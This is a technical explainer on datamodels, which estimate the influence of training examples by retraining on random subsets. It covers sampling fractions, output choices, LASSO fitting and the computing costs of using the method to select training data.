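# Datamodels: estimating the influence of training examples by retraining, and the cost of choosing training data this way

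## What a datamodel estimates

A datamodel is a function that predicts how a machine-learning model will behave on one chosen input, given only a list of the examples in the model's training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced the idea in *Datamodels* (2022). They trained a very large number of small image classifiers on random portions of a dataset, recorded how each classifier responded to a given photo, and fitted a simple formula that predicts the response from the training examples used. The formula assigns each training example a number that roughly measures how much its presence helps or hurts on that photo. These numbers suggest which examples to keep and which to throw away, but obtaining them usually takes far more computing than the training run they are supposed to improve.

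A learning algorithm here means everything that turns a training set into a trained model, including the network design, optimiser, learning rate and number of passes over the data. We can treat it as a single map that takes a training set S and returns a model. The experimenter then gives the model a fixed input x, the target example, and records one number that describes the response. The number might be the loss, which measures how badly the model did. For classifiers, Ilyas and colleagues preferred the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one, so a positive margin means a correct answer. They write f(x; S) for whichever number the experimenter picks.

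Training twice on the same S can give different values of f(x; S), because a neural network starts from random weights and the standard training method feeds it the data in small random batches. Two runs on identical data tend to reach about the same overall accuracy but can still give different predictions for a particular photo. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run as a random draw from a distribution over models, with the distribution determined by the training set.

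A datamodel estimates what the model would do on x if its training set had been different. Researchers call the attempt to answer this counterfactual question training data attribution.

### Removing one example at a time

The obvious way to measure the influence of a training example z is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting z, training again, and seeing what changes. The influence of z on the target example x is then the average of f(x; S) minus the average of f(x; S without z). This method is easy to explain and works with any kind of model, but it is impractical for a training set of realistic size.

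The first problem is that testing d examples, with C repeats each to average out the randomness, takes about C × d training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put C on the order of 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation tolerated in each estimate. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photos, σ = 0.1 means about 100 repeats per photo, or five million runs. Ilyas and colleagues' exceptionally fast code trained 40,000 CIFAR-10 models a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, and those models saw only half the photos each. Five million runs at that pace would take 125 days.

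An error of σ = 0.1 is still large. Feldman and Zhang measured the probability that the model classifies the target example correctly, so an error of 0.1 is ten percentage points, and few single photos out of 50,000 affect any one prediction that much. Reducing the error to one percentage point takes a hundred times as many training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) give the same scaling in their survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, and add that almost no one outside industry can train some leading models from scratch even once.

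The second problem is that, even without the noise, the effect being measured may be very small. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) used training sets small enough to test every pair of training and test examples, one with 150 handwritten digits and the other with 500 CIFAR-10 photos. For each training example, they compared networks trained with and without it, using ten random starting points and five late checkpoints from each run, and applied a t-test to the difference in loss. The mean p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photos. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and in a well-calibrated test it averages 0.5 for pure noise. The test therefore detected no effect for the typical pair of photos.

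Holding the starting weights fixed and varying only the batches lowered the mean p-value a good deal for the digits (to 0.025) but not much for the photos (to 0.487). Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a stable influence in most of their experiments, and they recommend trusting attribution only for those. Their networks were tiny. Larger datasets dilute each example's influence further, and larger models seem to make it less stable. On the same digits, with the starting weights again fixed, the mean p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer.

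*LoRIF* (2026) measured true leave-one-out effects to check an approximation that takes less compute. The experiment used 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and removed 50 of them, one at a time, under each of 50 random seeds. Within each seed, all runs shared their starting weights and batch order, which reduces noise. This took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Removing each of the 1,024 sequences in the same way would have taken 51,250 runs, for a training set that would fit in a few books. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026) still assumes that exact counterfactuals require retraining. It also warns that leave-one-out results are noisy enough that agreement with them does not guarantee a better attribution method.

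Even with unlimited compute, leave-one-out can underestimate the influence of redundant examples. If the training set holds ten near-copies of a photo, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each appears to have little influence, even though deleting all ten might change a great deal.

If many examples are left out at random in each run, every run gives some information about every example. Feldman and Zhang showed that on the order of 1/σ² runs then suffice for the whole dataset, whereas leave-one-out needs that many for each example. Datamodels build on this approach, which needs fewer runs but estimates something slightly different, namely the effect of adding an example to a random smaller training set, averaged over such sets.

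### The definition

The candidate pool is the full set of d training examples from which an experimenter may draw. Each subset S′ of the pool has an inclusion vector, written 1_S′, with d entries: 1 for each example in the subset and 0 for each example left out. (Ilyas and colleagues call it the characteristic vector.) For a pool of five photos, the subset made of the first, third and fourth has the inclusion vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

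A datamodel for the target example x is a function g that takes an inclusion vector and returns a prediction of f(x; S′). The experimenter picks a family of possible functions, collects many pairs of subsets and observed outputs, and keeps the member of the family with the smallest average error on those pairs. In principle g could be as complicated as one likes, even another neural network. Ilyas and colleagues used the plainest form available, a weighted sum:

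g(S′) = θ · 1_S′ + θ₀

Here θ is a list of d numbers, one datamodel weight per training example, and θ₀ is a constant. Since the inclusion vector holds only zeros and ones, the product θ · 1_S′ is the sum of the weights of the examples that are present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target example is a photo of a horse, θ₀ is 0.2, and the five photos in the pool have weights 1.1, 0, −0.4, 0.3 and 0. Training on the first, third and fourth photos should give a margin of 0.2 + 1.1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2. Leaving out the third should raise the margin to 1.6. Leaving out the first instead should lower it to 0.1, so the classifier would only just recognise the horse.

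The formula assumes that each example makes a fixed contribution, regardless of which other examples are in the training set. This is a strange assumption to make about a neural network, because training involves hundreds of steps on a function with no simple shape. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have very little justification for it beyond the accuracy of the resulting predictions, so confidence in the formula depends entirely on testing it against new training runs.

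A datamodel takes into account only which photos were in the training set, not what the photos contain. This makes the regression tractable, but it also means that an example from outside the pool has no weight. To estimate the influence of new data, someone has to train more models on it or find another way to guess.

### Average behaviour, one target at a time

A datamodel describes what a learning algorithm does on average. It does not describe any particular trained model, and this is easy to lose sight of. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the reason with a standard decomposition. Write f for the output of one training run on a given subset, E[f] for its average over many runs on that subset, and g for the prediction. Then

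E[(g − f)²] = (g − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first term on the right is the gap between the prediction and the average output, E[f]. A better datamodel can shrink this gap, and the best possible one returns E[f], which makes it zero. The second term is how much individual runs vary around their average. It does not involve g, so no datamodel can reduce it, however many models went into the fit.

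In the best-known figure in the datamodels paper, predicted and true margins lie almost on a straight line. Each "true" margin is an average over 100 models trained on the same subset. The ICLR blog post *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* points out that the relation looks noticeably less linear without enough averaging.

Ilyas and Engstrom also propose single-model attribution, which means predicting how a specific model would have come out with some of its training data missing. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that training has no randomness left. The second term is then zero, and perfect prediction becomes possible in principle. This task is harder than predicting the average over seeds, because perfect predictions for many seeds can be averaged to predict that average perfectly, but knowing the average is little help in predicting a given run.

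Which of them matters depends on the job. An auditor who wants to know why a deployed system gave a certain answer is asking about one model. Someone choosing data for a future training run mostly wants to know what the data will do in general, not under one particular seed. The average seems the right target for that purpose, although it can miss a training point's effect on the spread between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give an example from a small one-dimensional regression, where removing one training point shifts the average prediction only modestly but sharply increases the spread. A datamodel would give that point a modest weight, but someone who planned to train only once, at great expense, might care about it a lot.

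Each datamodel also applies to a single target example. The same training photo can help a model classify one horse photo and hurt it on another, so a training photo's datamodel weight depends on the target. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues estimated 60,000 datamodels, one for each of the 10,000 test photos and 50,000 training photos, with 50,000 weights apiece. They could use the same set of trained models for all the targets, because checking a trained model's output on another photo takes almost no compute. Choosing data for a whole task requires combining the weights from many target examples.

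### The procedure in outline

From raw data to a chosen training set, the work goes as follows.

1. Sample. Draw many random subsets of the candidate pool, all of the same size. The subsampling fraction, α, is the share of the pool that each one contains.
2. Retrain. Run the same learning algorithm from scratch on every subset.
3. Record. Evaluate each resulting model on the target examples, and store the outputs next to the subset's inclusion vector.
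4. Regress. For each target example, find the weights that best predict the recorded outputs from the inclusion vectors.
5. Test. Predict the outputs for subsets that played no part in the fit, and compare the predictions with what the models trained on them really did.
6. Select. Rank the pool by its weights, keep the examples that should help most on the target task, and train the final model on those.

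The original method stops at the fifth step. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to understand predictions, so they used the weights to find fragile predictions and test photos with near-duplicates in the training set.

Datamodel weights are attractive for choosing data because they measure usefulness to the learner, while many common filters measure resemblance to text that somebody already considers good. These measures can disagree. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used datamodels to pick training text for language models. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the text that helped was often related to question answering but did not follow the benchmark's format, and rival filters that looked for similar text did no better than random choice. *LoRIF* reports a comparable result for a model with seven billion parameters. An AI judge rated training examples chosen by the similarity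 of their internal representations as more relevant to the query than those chosen by LoGRA, a gradient-based method (2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale). But one extra training step on the examples chosen by similarity raised the probability of the target output much less (a score of 0.144, against 0.546 for LoGRA). Testing with a single extra step favors gradient methods, so it may exaggerate the gap.

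Whether it is worth measuring an example's usefulness this way depends on how much compute it takes. *Predicting Predictions with Datamodels*, a blog post by the method's inventors, reports that fitting datamodels for CIFAR-10 required training a few hundred thousand models, each of which took seconds. Nobody will train a large language model that many times to choose the data for one final run. A practical filter therefore has to get its weights from much smaller models or without mass retraining, and it has to save more compute in the final run than it used.

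## Retraining on random subsets

Before retraining starts, the experimenter has to decide how to draw the subsets, how large to make them, which output to record and how many models to train. Retraining uses most of the compute, and correcting a mistake in these choices usually means training the models again.

### Drawing the subsets

Ilyas and colleagues train each model on a random subset of αd examples, with every subset of that size equally likely. With α = 0.5 and the 50,000 training photos of CIFAR-10, each model trains on 25,000 photos.

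Choosing the subsets at random works like random assignment in a medical trial. The runs that include a particular horse photo and the runs that omit it have, on average, the same mixture of other training examples. If the models trained on the photo have a higher margin on the target example, the photo is the likely reason.

A common variant includes each example independently with probability α. The subset size then varies, but for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 it would rarely differ from 25,000 by more than a few hundred, so the difference hardly matters in practice. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out the theory for this variant in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*.

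Drawing random subsets from a large text collection takes some engineering. For *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), researchers trained 400 language models, each on its own random subset. Looking up every example in a long list of chosen ones was very slow, so they ran each example through a hash function, a formula that turns its input into a random-looking number, and used the result to decide whether to keep the example. Using a different hash function for each model makes the subsets independent, though their sizes are only approximately what was intended.

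Uniform sampling is simplest but may not be best. Ilyas and colleagues suggest using the weights estimated from earlier subsets to choose later ones, which might reduce the number of training runs.

### One pool of models for every target

The same trained models serve every target example, so Ilyas and colleagues could evaluate each CIFAR-10 model on all the photos as soon as its training ended. The regression uses only the inclusion vector and the margins, so they kept these and did not need to store the network. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) released these files in *datamodels data*. The files for the 310,000 models at α = 0.5 take up 49 gigabytes, or roughly 160 kilobytes per model.

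Once the networks are thrown away, anyone who wants to test a new target example has to train the whole pool again. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, instead keep the trained models and run all of them on each new target example. Changing the output function is easier because the public files include the CIFAR-10 models' raw scores for all ten classes, from which anyone can compute the loss or correctness instead of the margin.

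Because the targets share the same models, the errors in their estimates are also correlated. A model that does unusually well on one dog photo will probably do well on other dog photos too. Ilyas and colleagues note this correlation and suggest that regression methods designed for it might make better use of the training runs. The correlation also affects data selection, because averaging the weights over a hundred dog photos removes less noise than averaging a hundred independent estimates would.

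### Choosing the subsampling fraction

The subsampling fraction changes what the weights measure. Saunshi and colleagues proved that, with independent inclusion, unlimited runs and a plain least-squares fit, the weight of training example i is

θᵢ = E[f(x; S with i) − f(x; S without i)]

where S is a random subset drawn at the chosen inclusion probability. For CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 gives the average effect of adding a photo to about 5,000 others, and α = 0.75 gives the effect of adding it to about 37,500. These can be very different numbers.

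Ilyas and colleagues explain why with an example in which the target is a photo of a plane against a blue sky and the pool contains many similar photos. If α is close to 1, every subset has plenty of these photos, so every model recognises the target and the margin barely changes between runs. The regression then gives almost no weight to any one of them, just as leave-one-out underestimates the influence of near-copies. With a smaller α, some subsets lack most of the similar photos. The margin falls in those runs, and the regression divides the drop among the photos in the group.

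A small α works badly for an unusual photo that the model gets right only because of a few training images. Most subsets lack those images, but they also lack nearly all the others, so the regression tends to spread the effect over a large group of missing images. With a large α, most of the pool stays in each subset and the margin falls only when some of the important images are missing, so the regression puts the weight on them.

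A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, illustrates the effect. If most of the training points are present, only those right next to the target matter, but if nine in ten are missing, the closest one left may be some distance away, so points over a much wider area get some weight.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested this reasoning in a simulation, with an ordinary linear regression as the model. It had 125 training points and 150 yes-or-no features. Each feature was present in between 10% and 50% of the points, and so defined a subpopulation of about a dozen to about sixty points. They drew a million subsets, enough to make sampling error negligible, and fitted datamodels at various values of α. They then removed whole subpopulations and compared the true change in the regression's predictions with the change the datamodels predicted.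 The best value of α was higher for rarer features than for more common ones.

A linear regression on 125 points is very different from a neural network, and for neural networks the evidence is mostly visual. For one CIFAR-10 photo, the datamodel fitted at α = 0.1 found a set of near-duplicates that the one fitted at α = 0.5 missed, but for some other photos the reverse was true. Ilyas and colleagues say they have no precise theory of what α does.

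A small α also means weaker models. Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks reached 93.0% accuracy when trained on all the data, 89.6% at α = 0.5 and only 71.6% at α = 0.1. Their other dataset was a version of Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, with 21,404 training images in 62 classes. Accuracy on FMoW fell from 33.8% with all the data to 14.7% at α = 0.2. A CIFAR-10 datamodel fitted at α = 0.1 therefore describes networks that make four times as many mistakes as one trained on all the data, and a photo that improves these weaker networks may be redundant for a better one.

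It is hard to know in advance which α will reveal an effect. Lin and colleagues trained models on random subsets of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, which included training examples meant to make the model mislabel a certain test photo. They recorded the score each model gave to the wrong label. This score stayed the same when up to half of the training data was dropped at random, and changed only across subsets of between 10% and 50% of the data. A datamodel of the same score at α = 0.75 would therefore probably have shown almost no effect.

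They solve this by drawing a new inclusion probability for each run from a list of several values and estimating each example's average effect over that list. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the result is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint payoff among the players. Averaging protects against a badly chosen α, but it mixes effects at many training-set sizes, including some the user will never train at.

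People choosing training data usually know roughly what share of the pool they want to keep, and it seems sensible to set α near that share. Removing a few bad examples from a good pool requires knowing their effects when nearly everything else is present, while keeping only a tenth of the pool requires knowing effects in small training sets. Saunshi and colleagues warn that an output could, mathematically, behave very differently at inclusion probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, although they doubt that a trained network changes much when its training set grows by 20%. Even with a matching α, a carefully selected tenth of the pool differs from the random subsets used to fit the datamodel.

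### Choosing the output

For a classifier, the simplest output to record is correctness, which is 1 if the model gets the target example right and 0 if it gets it wrong. This loses a lot of information, since a narrow mistake counts the same as a large one. Correctness also often doesn't vary from model to model. On over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test photos, the models that Ilyas and colleagues trained were either all right or all wrong. For those photos the regression has no variation to fit, and more runs at the same α are unlikely to help much.

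The alternatives are the model's confidence (the probability it gives the correct class), the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) and the margin. The textbook version of least-squares regression assumes normally distributed noise, so to choose among these outputs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on one random subset and tested whether the 200 outputs for each test photo followed a normal distribution. For correctness, confidence and loss, the test rejected normality for almost every photo. For the margin, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if the outputs were normal.

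They call this a heuristic, and say that normally distributed outputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for the regression to work. The test also examines only the noise between runs on the same data. It doesn't check whether the average margin is close to a weighted sum of the examples present, as a linear datamodel requires.

Saunshi and colleagues give a reason why the margin might do better on that point too. Suppose the probability of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve with the number of training photos present from a related group. When most of the group is present, the probability is close to 1 and deleting one photo barely changes it, but deleting most of the group could bring it close to 0. Adding up the effects of single deletions then greatly underestimates their combined effect. In the extreme case of a sharp threshold, the error grows exponentially with the number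 of photos deleted. The log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)), where f is now the probability of a correct answer, is close to the margin and has no upper limit. It turns the S-curve into a straight line, so the single effects add up exactly.

The line is straight because Saunshi and colleagues assumed a curve whose log-odds are linear, and real networks may not behave this way. Still, the example shows how an effect can appear in a margin but not in a probability. This may also have happened in the poisoning experiment, where Lin and colleagues recorded a score that cannot go above 1. Some of the flat stretch may come from that choice of output, and a margin might have kept changing.

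The choice between correctness and margin made a large difference in practice. Ilyas and colleagues used 100,000 CIFAR-10 models to estimate each training photo's effect in the simplest way, as the average output with the photo minus the average without it. When they used these effects to predict the outputs of new models, the rank correlation between predicted and true outputs was 0.053 for correctness and 0.213 for the margin. This comparison is a little unfair to correctness, which takes only two values. But the effects estimated from margins also predicted correctness better. Given one model that got a photo right and one that got it wrong, the margin effects ranked the correct model higher 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the effects estimated from correctness and 50% for guessing.

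Later researchers have often predicted the loss instead, as in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025). The loss is a natural choice for selecting data because the aim is usually to lower average loss on a target task. The normality test is some reason for caution, but Ilyas and colleagues ran it on small image classifiers, and other models may behave differently.

### How many models

Ilyas and colleagues trained nearly four million models for their main estimates, counting both datasets:

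| α | CIFAR-10 photos per subset | CIFAR-10 models | FMoW models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1,500,000 | none |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.75 | 37,500 | 600,000 | 300,000 |

They trained another 10,000 models for each setting to test the results, which brings the total to just over four million.

A photo is present in only a tenth of the runs at α = 0.1 and absent from only a quarter of them at α = 0.75, but the number of CIFAR-10 models multiplied by the smaller of α and 1 − α is always 150,000. Each photo is therefore present in at least 150,000 runs and absent from at least 150,000. For FMoW this minimum is 75,000. The CIFAR-10 models at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 trained on the same total amount of data, because the settings with more runs used smaller subsets. The models at α = 0.75 trained on three times as much.

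Feldman and Zhang got by with far fewer. They proved that, with t runs and correctness as the output, the mean squared error of each estimated effect is at most about

1/(αt) + 1/((1 − α)t)

This is smallest at α = 0.5, where it equals 4/t. They chose α = 0.7 to stay closer to the effect of removing an example from the full training set, and trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 models, the formula gives a typical error of at most 3.5 percentage points. That was accurate enough to find the pairs they were looking for, where one training photo changes the chance of getting a test photo right by at least 15 points. Ranking a whole pool is harder because most effects are much smaller than that.

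With fewer than 50,000 runs, a CIFAR-10 datamodel has more weights than observations. Ilyas and colleagues used the simple difference of averages on 25,000 models, with correctness as the output, and got a rank correlation of 0.028 on new runs. Using 100,000 models raised it to 0.053, still far below the correlation they got using the margin with the same number of models. Switching to the margin therefore helped more than quadrupling the number of runs, although estimates from too few runs are very noisy whatever the output. A regression that assumes most weights are zero needs less data. Lin and colleagues showed that if only k examples matter, the number of runs has to grow roughly as k log d, which can be much less than d.

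Before training a large pool, it would be useful to know whether a linear datamodel can fit the target at all. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate this from a number of runs that does not depend on the size of the pool. They train models on pairs of random subsets with a chosen degree of overlap, ρ, which runs from 0 for independent draws to 1 for identical subsets, and average the product of the two outputs. The result is a polynomial in ρ:

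h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

Here B₀ is the square of the average output, B₁ is the variation due to single examples, and the later terms come from combinations of two or more. Measuring h at a few values of ρ gives an estimate of B₀ and B₁, and the remainder is the part that no weighted sum can capture.

For almost half of 1,000 test examples, this leftover part was less than a tenth of the average squared margin. That standard is generous because the average squared margin includes B₀, so a photo with a large margin in every run meets it easily, even if the datamodel explains none of the variation between runs. This may be partly why the fit looked best for photos that the models got confidently right or confidently wrong.

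Another way to reduce the number of training runs is to include or exclude whole groups of examples, such as everything from one website. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for a small arithmetic task into 24 groups and trained a new transformer on each of up to 1,024 subsets. There are 16.8 million possible subsets, but 1,024 are plenty for estimating 24 weights. With only one weight per group, this method can't pick out the good examples within a group.

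Groups may also interact in ways that a weighted sum misses. In this task, each question required combining three relations, and several groups taught the same relation. A group could therefore be useless without groups that taught the other relations, or redundant if another group taught the same one. A datamodel that allowed for interactions had 89% less prediction error than a linear one. But Heidari and colleagues designed the task to have strong interactions. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on facts: the share of variance explained rose from 0.58 to 0.67.

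The number of training runs needed remains the main obstacle to estimating the influence of single examples. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) states that retraining-based methods such as datamodels are out of reach even for academic labs with moderate resources.

### When the target is in the training set

When a target example is itself in the candidate pool, as most of the CIFAR-10 targets were, the regression for that target needs to leave out the runs that trained on it. A network that has trained on a photo will often classify it correctly simply because it has memorised the label, and this effect can outweigh the influence of all the other examples. Feldman and Zhang found that for about 32% of ImageNet training images, having the image in the training set raised the chance of classifying it correctly by an estimated 30 percentage points or more.

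The remedy is to leave out every run whose subset contained the target. Each target loses a different set of runs, but no additional models need to be trained. For CIFAR-10, this removes half of the 300,000 runs at α = 0.5 and three quarters of the 600,000 at α = 0.75, leaving 150,000 in each case. The rule applies only to the target itself, so near-duplicates among the other training examples stay in the regression and can still get large weights.

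## Fitting the weights

After training, the experimenter has a table for each target example. Each row holds one subset's inclusion vector and the margin of the model trained on that subset.

The obvious way to fit the weights to this table is ordinary least squares, which picks the ones with the smallest average squared error. With 50,000 weights and noisy margins, however, it also fits a lot of the noise. Ilyas and colleagues instead chose the θ and θ₀ that minimise

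(1/m) Σⱼ (θ · 1_Sⱼ + θ₀ − f(x; Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

where m is the number of trained models and Sⱼ is the subset used for the jth one. The first term is the average squared error. The second is the ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights, and λ controls how much it counts. Statisticians call this method LASSO.

Saunshi and colleagues showed that, assuming independent inclusion and unlimited runs, LASSO moves each ordinary least-squares weight towards zero by λ/(2α(1 − α)), which is 2λ at α = 0.5. Any weight smaller than that in magnitude becomes zero. A penalty on the squared weights would instead shrink them all by the same factor, without setting any to zero.

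The penalty is useful because the number of runs is limited, which leaves most of the 50,000 estimates mainly noise. Setting those estimates to zero removes more noise than signal. With unlimited runs, ordinary least squares would give the best linear prediction without a penalty.

### Why most weights should be near zero

LASSO works well if only a small share of the training examples matter for any one target, a property called sparsity. Ilyas and colleagues expect sparsity because a prediction probably doesn't depend on every training example. For example, the margin on a horse photo may depend on a few hundred photos of horses and deer, but hardly at all on any particular photo of a truck.

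Feldman and Zhang found some evidence for this in ImageNet. They searched for effects of at least 15 percentage points and found 1,462 test photos influenced by a memorised training photo, 1,298 of them by only one. However, the 1,462 are only about 3% of the test photos, and the search could have missed many smaller effects.

Lin and colleagues call sparsity a strong assumption, but they expect it to hold for poisoned data, where a few examples cause the error, and for unusual targets that depend on a few similar training examples. Their theory also covers a weaker version, in which a few effects are large and the rest are small. Sparsity is less clearly suited to a broad target task, such as general language ability, because thousands of documents might each help a little and LASSO could set many of their weights to zero.

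Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted with a larger subsampling fraction α had fewer non-zero weights, which is consistent with their view that a large α picks up the effects of small groups of training examples.

When two columns of the data are strongly correlated, LASSO tends to give the weight to one and drop the other. Random sampling mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the photos contain, so even two near-identical photos have unrelated columns in the inclusion matrix.

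### Choosing the penalty

The best λ depends on the target, because some predictions rely on more training examples than others and some are noisier. Ilyas and colleagues tried 100 values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with the largest 100 times the smallest. They set aside 50,000 trained models, fitted the weights on the rest at each value, and kept the λ whose weights best predicted the margins of the 50,000. They then refitted the weights on all the models with that λ. Most projects could not train 50,000 models in total, let alone set that many aside to choose λ.

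Without a penalty (λ = 0), the weights predicted margins well for the models used in the fit but badly for new models. A fit to 300,000 models without a penalty had a larger error on new models than a fit to 10,000 models with the best penalty.

A textbook approximation helps explain this. Fitting d weights to m noisy observations by ordinary least squares adds an error of about d/(m − d) times the noise variance. For 50,000 weights and 300,000 models, the added error is about a fifth of the noise variance. Margins vary a great deal between runs on the same data, so this error may exceed all the variance the weights could explain. If so, a penalty heavy enough to set nearly all the weights to zero would also have predicted better than ordinary least squares. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using a penalty, but weak evidence that 10,000 models are enough.

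### Solving 60,000 regressions

At α = 0.5, the inclusion matrix for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 columns and 300,000 rows, one for each model. That makes 15 billion entries, or about 60 gigabytes at four bytes each. At α = 0.1 there are 1.5 million models, so the matrix is five times as large. Ilyas and colleagues also had to solve up to 60,000 regressions, one for each target photo.

Standard LASSO programs ran out of memory or did not finish in a reasonable time. An existing GPU program that used the SAGA algorithm finished, but took several GPU-hours per datamodel. Even at two GPU-hours each, 60,000 regressions would have taken 120,000 GPU-hours, while training the 300,000 models took about 1,440.

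SAGA reads a small batch of rows at a time, adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that batch, and then shrinks them towards zero. Ilyas and colleagues sped it up mainly by using a faster data loader, which let several regressions read the same copy of the inclusion matrix in memory, and by solving for all the test photos at once. They could solve for the photos together because every photo uses the same matrix and only the margins differ. One pass through the matrix could then update 10,000 datamodels. They rewrote parts of the solver to fit that many into GPU memory.

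The regression can be a small part of the work. *STRIDE* (2026) also uses LASSO to recover sparse weights, but instead of retraining, it uses learned "steering operators" to estimate how a language model would respond to each subset. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 500 queries, the whole procedure took 9.93 hours, including 0.34 hours for LASSO.

### A pool of four examples

A very small case shows what the fitted weights mean. Suppose the pool has four examples, A, B, C and D, which add 2, 1, 0 and −1 to the output, and the output with no examples is 1. There is no noise, and every subset contains two examples. The six possible subsets then give these outputs:

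| AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between the average output with and without each example comes out as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average with it | 3 | 7/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| Average without it | 1 | 5/3 | 7/3 | 3 |
| Difference | 2 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2 |

The ranking is right, but C looks harmful even though it has no effect. Every subset contains two examples, so including C means leaving out one of the other three, which loses an effect of 2/3 on average. In general, when the effects add up and all subsets have the same size, the difference for an example equals its own effect minus the average effect of the others. If each example were instead included independently with probability 1/2, the differences would equal the true effects.

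More runs at the same subset size would not help identify the true weights. Those weights are 2, 1, 0 and −1, with a constant of 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every weight and adding 1 to the constant gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, with a constant of 2. Both versions predict 4 for AB, 0 for CD, and the same outputs for the other four pairs. Their predictions differ only at other sizes. For ABC, the first predicts 4 and the second 3.5. For CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, where each subset has 25,000 images, adding 0.001 to every weight and subtracting 25 from the constant changes no prediction for subsets of that size.

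When all the subsets have the same size, a negative weight can therefore mean only that the example is worse than the average one. This is useful to someone choosing exactly two examples from this pool, because C would take the place of a better example. But someone who relied on the weight to decide whether to delete C and train on the other three would wrongly expect an improvement.

LASSO resolves the ambiguity through its penalty, which does not apply to the constant. Moving a shared amount from the weights into the constant can therefore lower the penalty without changing the predictions. If most of the pool has about the same small effect, LASSO sets those weights to zero, and the other weights show effects relative to that shared effect.

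### Differences of averages and least squares

The calculation in the table is the estimator that Feldman and Zhang used in 2020, with correctness as the output. They define an example's influence as the average effect of adding it to a random subset one smaller than the chosen size. For C, this would be 0, but their algorithm compares subsets of equal size with and without the example, which gives −2/3. In a pool of thousands, the difference between the two values is tiny because it equals the average effect of one example.

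Ilyas and colleagues proved (Lemma 1) that at α = 0.5, with unlimited runs, ordinary least squares gives the same weights as this estimator up to a scale factor. Random sampling makes the inclusion of any two examples almost uncorrelated, so least squares can fit each weight almost separately. For a single example, the best-fitting weight is the difference between the two averages.

Fixing the subset size leaves a slight negative correlation, because including one example leaves less room for the rest. This makes the difference of averages larger than the least-squares weight by a factor of d/(d − 1). In the pool of four, the least-squares solution with the smallest weights is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and multiplying by 4/3 gives the differences in the table. The lemma itself has an approximate factor, 1 + 2/d, which would be 1.5 here. For 50,000 photos, both factors are practically 1. (The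 lemma also codes absent examples as −1 instead of 0, which halves the weights.)

LASSO predicts much better than differences of averages with a realistic number of runs, although the two methods agree in the limit. When Ilyas and colleagues used 100,000 CIFAR-10 models and the margin as the output, switching to LASSO raised the rank correlation between predictions and the outputs of new models from 0.213 to 0.320 and lowered the mean squared error from 2.052 to 1.382. Using the weights to choose between two models also gave the correct one 72% of the time, up from 65%.

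Most of this gain probably comes from removing noise. With m runs at α = 0.5, each difference of averages has an error variance of about 4s²/m, where s² is the variance of the margin between models. A prediction adds up the weights of 25,000 photos, along with their errors. Across random subsets, these errors contribute a variance of about ds²/m. With 50,000 photos, that is half the total variance of the margin for 100,000 models and twice the total for 25,000 models. LASSO avoids most of this noise by setting the small weights to zero.

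### How many models a sparse fit needs

Ordinary least squares needs at least as many models as weights. Sparsity relaxes this requirement. Lin and colleagues proved that if k of the d examples have an effect, the total error of the LASSO weights (the square root of the summed squared errors) is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(k log d / m)

Halving the error takes four times as many models. If k stays the same, the number of models needed grows with the logarithm of the pool size, so a pool of five million examples needs only about 43% more models than a pool of 50,000. But if a fixed share of the pool matters, k grows with the pool and this advantage largely disappears.

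Lin and colleagues gave each run its own inclusion probability p. Runs with a high p include most of the pool, so the presence of one example predicts the presence of the others, which complicates the regression. To remove this correlation, they replaced the ones and zeros in the inclusion matrix with values proportional to 1/p for examples that are present and −1/(1 − p) for absent ones. Every column then averages zero at every p.

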